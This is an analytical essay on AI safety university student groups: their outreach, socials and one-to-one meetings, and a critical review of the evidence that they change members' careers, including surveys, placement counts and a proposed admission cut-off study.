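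An organizer from the University of Chicago reported better results in a comment on Georgia Tech's 2025 retrospective. At Chicago, experienced organizers manage the projects, and outside mentors usually contribute a little time. The organizer argued that SPAR has become too competitive for students such as an impressive first-year with no research experience, and that a campus group can fill this gap and help them get their first safety job about a year sooner. The organizer gave no figures and admitted to being biased, mainly about how soon AI will become very powerful.

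Georgia Tech's organizers replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who come to them for research have no previous exposure to it. They thought it was more valuable to offer a first published paper on AI safety. The two groups may just attract different students, in which case the same programme could be worthwhile in Chicago but mostly redundant at Georgia Tech.

### Advertising and the choice of risks

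The advice on mailing lists has the most consistent support. At UBC, department newsletters were by far the most effective channel, and organizers only had to email a short text about the group to the staff who ran them. Stalls at two club fairs brought in around 100 interested people, but took a long time and often missed the most promising students. Announcements in lectures did little. Georgia Tech's organizers rated mailing lists for particular degrees and majors as their best outreach for the effort in 2024–25, ahead of campus screens and word of mouth. In Buenos Aires, a sympathetic faculty member sent the emails and vouched for the group. These are impressions, since none of the groups published sign-ups by channel, but three groups in different countries reached the same view, and the approach takes very little effort to try.

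UBC's founders, Lucy and Josh, started with a broad definition of AI safety that covered extinction as well as bias, misinformation and deepfakes, but emphasized the largest risks. Many students joined because of the present-day problems, and the people most worried about extinction were consistently outnumbered. The founders describe a tug-of-war over what the group should talk about. They advise organizers who care mainly about catastrophic risk to start small, establish that focus, and then expand.

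The organizer in Buenos Aires mentioned no trouble from the gradual approach, which may be because the course led participants to catastrophic risk whatever had attracted them. UBC's members, by contrast, also had a say in discussion groups and socials. The organizers at OASIS were probably right that a group should be open about its focus, if only because it's awkward to narrow it later.

### Professors, graduate students and undergraduates

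Georgia Tech's record supports the advice to do more outreach to faculty. Its organizers met individually with about eight new professors in 2025–26. These meetings led to several research projects, a free conference room and verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to contribute to a proposed AI safety research centre. The year before, the organizers had attracted senior faculty to a tabletop exercise about advanced AI, even though the professors found the rules ridiculous.

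UBC's founders went to networking events, used personal connections and wrote to a few professors they didn't know, but these efforts achieved little. They blamed a lack of time and a shortage of faculty who already cared about the subject. Both groups are at large universities with strong computer science departments, so a university's size alone doesn't predict how much a group can expect.

In 2025 some organizers also began to argue for prioritizing graduate students. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, which draws on conversations at the January OASIS workshop, starts from the possibility that AI will soon automate nearly all remote work, including safety research. It argues that groups should then favour people who could do useful research within two or three years, mainly graduate students and skilled researchers, and prefer small gatherings of well-informed people to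 large events. Georgia Tech's group adopted a similar policy that year but also wanted first-years, who are still deciding what to do and can help run the club for longer.

A commenter replied that the advice overstated the advantage of graduate students. The commenter argued that people with little experience in AI safety have often done some of its best work, and that undergraduates will often look more promising over a two-year period. The author welcomed this argument because undergraduates are easier to involve. Neither side offered data, and the disagreement is partly about whether prior research training matters much in such a young field.

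The post's claim that graduate students are hard to attract may hold mainly for PhD students. Graduate students made up 54 of the 150 applicants to the autumn technical course at Georgia Tech, and the organizers accepted half of them, compared with 18 of 67 undergraduates. But 34 of the 54 were master's students, and Georgia Tech has a very large online master's programme in computer science, which many universities lack. The number of PhD applicants fell from 20 in autumn to six in spring. A reading group for graduate students averaged about eight people, with five regulars.

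### Talks, socials and overwork

The records give less support to the unanimous vote for socials every week or two. UBC held three large social events in the year, each with 30 to more than 50 people. Its founders recommend some structure, such as icebreakers or a short presentation, because newcomers often feel lost without it. BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow*, a funding appeal, reports monthly events with 50 to 80 people, about half of them new. Georgia Tech's organizers are moving away from socials that have no specific purpose, after a mixer with another club led to nothing, but they are adding a coffee shop trip for each cohort between its second and third sessions. The Finnish organizers regretted not holding socials from the start, because participants who didn't know each other rarely worked together.

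Perhaps the advice should cover when to hold socials and for whom, rather than how often. A social early in a course, for people who will keep meeting, has a clearer use than another evening open to anyone.

At Oxford, socials did better than talks. The student who ran the group for a year writes in *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* that the talks took a lot of effort, that most of the highly engaged participants were keen on socials without them, and that two or three talks would have been enough to bring in newcomers. Georgia Tech's spring talks, by contrast, drew a median of about 45 people in person, though the group found that explanations of single technical papers were too narrow and hard to follow.

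The Oxford organizer also tried to serve philosophers, economists, engineers and computer scientists at once, and felt the group did many things adequately but few very well. UBC's founders took on too much after a successful launch. Both accounts fit the advice to run a few programmes well, but they come from organizers looking back on a tiring year, who are unlikely to wish they had done more.

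Oxford struggled to find successors partly because it had succeeded in recruiting technical students, who found research more interesting, and higher-status, than running a club. Georgia Tech now gives prospective organizers a two-week trial with real operational work, which is a better test of reliability than an interview. UBC's founders suggest talking individually with the most engaged members well before the end of the year.

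### One-to-one meetings

None of the 27 recommendations mentions one-to-one meetings with members. Khire and colleagues call these meetings probably the most underused tool a group has, and rank them second among their lessons, after concentrating on a few exceptional people. They argue that students rarely change career plans because of readings and talks alone. An organizer meeting a student individually can find out what the student believes about AI, what is holding them back, and which opportunity would suit them.

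The group's leaders hold about four such meetings a week with new people. New organizers also meet with an experienced partner for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. The retrospective offers three success stories as evidence. The organizers chose these stories because they turned out well, and they don't say how many other conversations had no effect. They also seek out the most promising members for extra attention, so the people who get the most meetings are the ones most likely to do well anyway.

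## Whether groups change careers, and how that has been measured

*AI Safety University Organizing* treats directing students into high-impact positions as a key part of a club's purpose, but proposes no way to check whether a group's activities lead anyone into a job. The evidence published since is mainly a small survey at one university, some counts of people who found work, and a larger survey of people already in or near the field.

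### Asking participants before and after

At UBC, Lucy and Josh asked people in the introductory course how much they agreed with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." Participants answered anonymously on a five-point scale after the first session and after the seventh and final one. The mean rose from 3.41 (22 responses) to 3.69 (16 responses). The median was 3.5 both times.

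The mean could have risen entirely because people left, without anyone changing their answer. The first 22 answers add up to 75 and the last 16 to 59. If the 16 people who answered at the end were all among the first 22 and gave the same answers both times, the other six people's initial answers would total 16, an average of about 2.67.

The medians make this somewhat less likely. If everyone gave a whole number, a median of 3.5 means that exactly half the respondents chose 4 or 5, which is 11 people in the first survey and eight in the second. If the only difference was that six people left, three of them must have agreed with the sentence and three not, and at least two must have chosen the lowest answer for the six answers to add up to 16. That is possible, but it would be a fairly odd group to lose. Probably a few participants did change their answers, or some of the final 16 had missed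 the first survey. Half the respondents said they intended such a career at the start, and half said so at the end.

A real increase wouldn't show that the course caused it either, because nobody surveyed similar students who hadn't taken the course. The first survey also came after a session, so it would miss any early effect. Josh forgot to repeat the survey in the second semester. A group could improve on this by asking participants to put the same private code word on both forms, which would keep the answers anonymous but let organizers compare each person's answers over time.

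Josh had expected more, having put some weight on the idea that students think so little about their careers that good arguments about AI risk would redirect many of them. As a facilitator, he didn't get the impression that this was happening. One of his explanations is that AI safety careers don't feel attainable, since paid positions are few and competitive, UBC faculty show little interest, and the group has no alumni in impressive jobs to point to. Some students also face financial pressure or family expectations. Others may not believe in the problem strongly enough to study unpaid while they apply for jobs, and Josh thinks it often takes months or years to absorb the arguments fully.

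The survey can't separate these explanations, because it covered only intentions. It would have helped to also ask participants how serious they thought the risk was. If they came to see it as more serious but their intentions didn't change, the obstacle would more likely be jobs or money than the arguments. The new organizers at UBC plan to work mostly on making AI safety careers more attainable, through projects that students can show to employers and monthly dinners with people in Vancouver who work in the field.

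### Engaged members and past fellows

At Georgia Tech in 2024–25, under 20% of fellows became engaged members, but over 90% of engaged members were past fellows. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* describes the course as "high recall and low precision", meaning that it includes nearly everyone who will become engaged, along with many people who won't.

Both percentages can be true because they are shares of different totals. The group's 16 cohorts, at about seven people each, make about 112 fellows. If 20 of them become engaged, that is 18% of the fellows. If two more people become engaged without taking the course, 20 of the 22 engaged members, or 91%, are past fellows.

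Neither percentage measures the course's counterfactual effect. Both would be the same whether, without the course, those 20 people would have found another way into AI safety or all gone into finance. The 90% figure is also high partly because the club recruits its organizers from graduates of the course. The 20% figure could miss people who never came back to the club but took a relevant job three years later. Engagement figures are still useful for running a group, because organizers can use them to estimate how many cohorts they need to find the next few organizers.

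### Counting people who found work

UBC's founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, out of roughly 50 who joined a programme in the first year. Before that year began, they had hoped that within two years at least four people would be working in the field because of the group. They guess that the group played a causal role in at least some of the seven decisions, so it is unclear whether they met that goal.

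One of their recruits shows why they are right to be careful. Lucy met him at a dance class, where they talked about AI. He already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later got into MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. The group may have helped him, but he was a strong candidate before he heard of it.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reports that more than 15 members have gone into paid fellowships and full-time roles since its previous update. They went to places including MATS, the AI evaluation organization METR, Meta's alignment team and the Georgia House of Representatives. The group doesn't say how many of these roles are permanent jobs, and a fellowship of a few months might not lead to one. It also says that almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in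 AI safety early on. This may help organizers decide whom to spend time on, but it also makes it more likely that some of these people would have entered the field without the group.

Some of the successes are organizers, not ordinary members. One Georgia Tech student joined the team within about a week of a dinner with a director, then did a fellowship and is now METR's chief of staff. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* observes that organizers have often had the most impactful careers to come out of these groups. UBC's founders are also moving on to direct work in AI safety and say that organizing connected them to the field. Running a club may well be better career preparation than attending one, though it also attracts people who were already committed. A count that mixes organizers and members is therefore weak evidence of how the introductory course affects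 a typical student.

Kairos (2026) reports the largest count, about 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after joining one of its programmes. This covers all of Kairos's programmes, including SPAR, so it isn't a figure for university groups. Pathfinder's participants are organizers, so an ordinary member of a club that Kairos supports would probably be counted only if they also joined another programme.

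Kairos went through its past programme data, had an AI agent search for people now in full-time AI safety jobs, and checked each case by hand. It counted only employers it considered mission-aligned. Kairos calls the result conservative, which seems fair, since such a search will miss people who don't list their jobs publicly. In 2026, Kairos advertised that it had trained more than 1,200 people through its main programmes. Eighty people would be about 7% of them, but many joined recently and have had little time to find work.

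Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 outcomes are mostly due to its efforts. It points out that it works with people early, that many of the 80 had been through no other organization's programmes, and that it surveys participants before and after. This evidence is relevant, but someone with no other programme on record may still have been reading about AI risk for years. Kairos also gives no survey results that would let a reader check that fraction.

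Kairos also now estimates that its top participants need five to nine months to start having an impact, down from one to three years. The new estimate applies to roughly the top 10% of people in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Kairos thinks the main cause of the change is a stronger sense of urgency, with more people leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. The new estimate may also be somewhat too short because it leaves out people who are still looking for a job. Anyone who joined a year ago and has already found one took at most a year, and slower participants will raise the average later. If Kairos also judges people promising partly because they move fast, that would shorten the estimate further.

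The change matters because Kairos has responded by expanding its support for university groups. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, and in autumn 2025 Kairos had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. Coefficient Giving has now given Kairos $50 million for two years across all its work. Kairos's plans include a dedicated team for groups, which would fund regional organizers and start clubs at more top universities. The growth shows that students want the support and that a funder believes in it, but it isn't evidence that the support changes careers.

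### The 2023 survey

In July 2026, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that Kairos funds to find founders for new clubs, supported its case by citing a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks. It wrote that the survey had found university groups to be the single most common career influence. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran the survey, and Asya Bergal of its capacity-building team describes it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

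The survey had 329 respondents who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed relatively likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at policy and research organizations, and promising people early in their careers. In one section, they were asked to list, without prompts, the four most important influences on their current career path. University groups were named most often, by 82 people (25%). The career advice organization 80,000 Hours was named by 66, effective altruism conferences by 38, and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on AI risk, by 37.

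So the Seeding Initiative's claim has a real basis, but the ranking depends on how Coefficient Giving sorted the answers, a process Bergal calls somewhat subjective. All the university groups share one category, while each writer has a separate one. The six writers in the published table have 101 mentions between them. These come from fewer than 101 people, since some respondents will have named more than one writer, but a single category for writing might well have come first.

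Most of the 82 people were probably thinking of effective altruism groups, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when very few AI safety clubs existed. *Rekindling the Fire*, a talk Jessica McCurdy gave as CEA's head of groups, lists an unreleased Open Philanthropy survey, apparently this one, under data on effective altruism groups. The result is decent evidence that student clubs can matter to people's careers, but much weaker evidence about clubs that teach AI safety to students who have never heard of effective altruism.

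Bergal also acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do this kind of work, and that people may have thought of programmes that Coefficient Giving funds because Coefficient Giving was asking. She says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data. Eli Rose, who worked on a similar survey in 2020, says the team deliberately looked for people likely to have been influenced fairly recently. Choosing respondents this way is reasonable for learning which programmes people find useful, but it would overstate how often people in the field as a whole owe their careers to one.

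The survey also left out everyone who had joined a club and then gone into something else. Like Georgia Tech's 90% figure, its results come from tracing the backgrounds of people who had already succeeded.

### Who gets the credit

Bergal's best answer to the doubt about self-selection is probably the individual stories, which she admits she partly cherry-picked. Max Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming, but didn't know that anyone was working on making it go well. At Harvard he met people who were, and this turned his vague interest into something he could act on. Self-selection and influence can therefore both be present, because a student may arrive interested and still need the group.

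Other stories suggest a smaller effect. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, guessed that friends from the Oxford effective altruism group had made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Six months is worth something, especially to people who expect very powerful AI soon, but counting placements would credit the group with her whole career.

Several organizations can also claim credit for the same person. Adam Kaufman attributes his job at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to the Harvard group, a conversation with a researcher at one of its retreats, and an internship. If he needed all three to get the job, each can correctly be credited with it, but a funder who adds up the credits will count three jobs instead of one. Georgia Tech's list of placements includes many SPAR projects, so a student who went from the club through SPAR to a job could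 appear in both Georgia Tech's count and Kairos's.

Nearly all the figures come from people with a stake in the answer. Coefficient Giving asked about programmes it funds, Kairos counted its own graduates, and the clubs reported on themselves. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and UBC's founders published a result that disappointed them. But when a project funded by Kairos cites a survey by Kairos's main backer, the citation isn't a second, separate finding.

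A commenter on Kairos's announcement asked how Kairos would keep the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. Someone who runs a university group replied that Kairos screens hard for motivation, and that far fewer people work on safety than on making AI more capable, so training one person for each would probably still be worthwhile. The commenter wasn't persuaded. Counting placements can't settle this disagreement, but a group could report how many former members went to work on making AI more capable, which Kairos's count leaves out.

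### A test that groups could run

Many groups already turn applicants away, so they could compare people they admit with people they reject. Organizers could score every application, admit everyone above a fixed cut-off, and follow the applicants just above and just below it. Those applicants probably have similar ability and prior interest. If noticeably more of those admitted were working in AI safety two years later, the course would be the most likely reason.

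The organizers at OASIS preferred a threshold to a fixed acceptance rate, so some groups may need to change little except their record-keeping. They would need to record any exceptions, such as an exciting applicant admitted despite a low score. They would also need to record whether rejected applicants took an online course or were admitted the following term, since either would make the effect look smaller. Drawing lots among the borderline applicants would give a cleaner comparison.

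No single club has enough borderline applicants for a study comparing those admitted with those rejected. UBC accepted 32 of 58 applicants in its first term, and only a few of those would have been close to the cutoff. If 10% of the rejected applicants and 20% of the admitted ones ended up in the field, a study would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Twenty clubs with ten borderline applicants in each group could supply them in one term. Pathfinder already works with more than twenty clubs, though not all of them will have more applicants than places.

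Kairos could also do the follow-up. It is piloting Talent Commons, a database of information about programme participants and job applicants, held with their consent, and hopes it will become a way to track the impact of programmes like these. For this test, the database would have to include people the clubs rejected, and whoever looked up applicants' jobs shouldn't know who had been admitted.

The cut-off test would measure the course's effect only on borderline applicants, not on the strongest students, on whom Georgia Tech's organizers spend most of their effort. It also wouldn't measure the value of having a group at all. The Seeding Initiative is better placed to study that, because it has a list of 36 priority universities without a group. If it chose at random which ones to approach first, it could later compare how many students from the early and late universities had entered the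 field. The numbers at each university would be small, so the answer might take several years.
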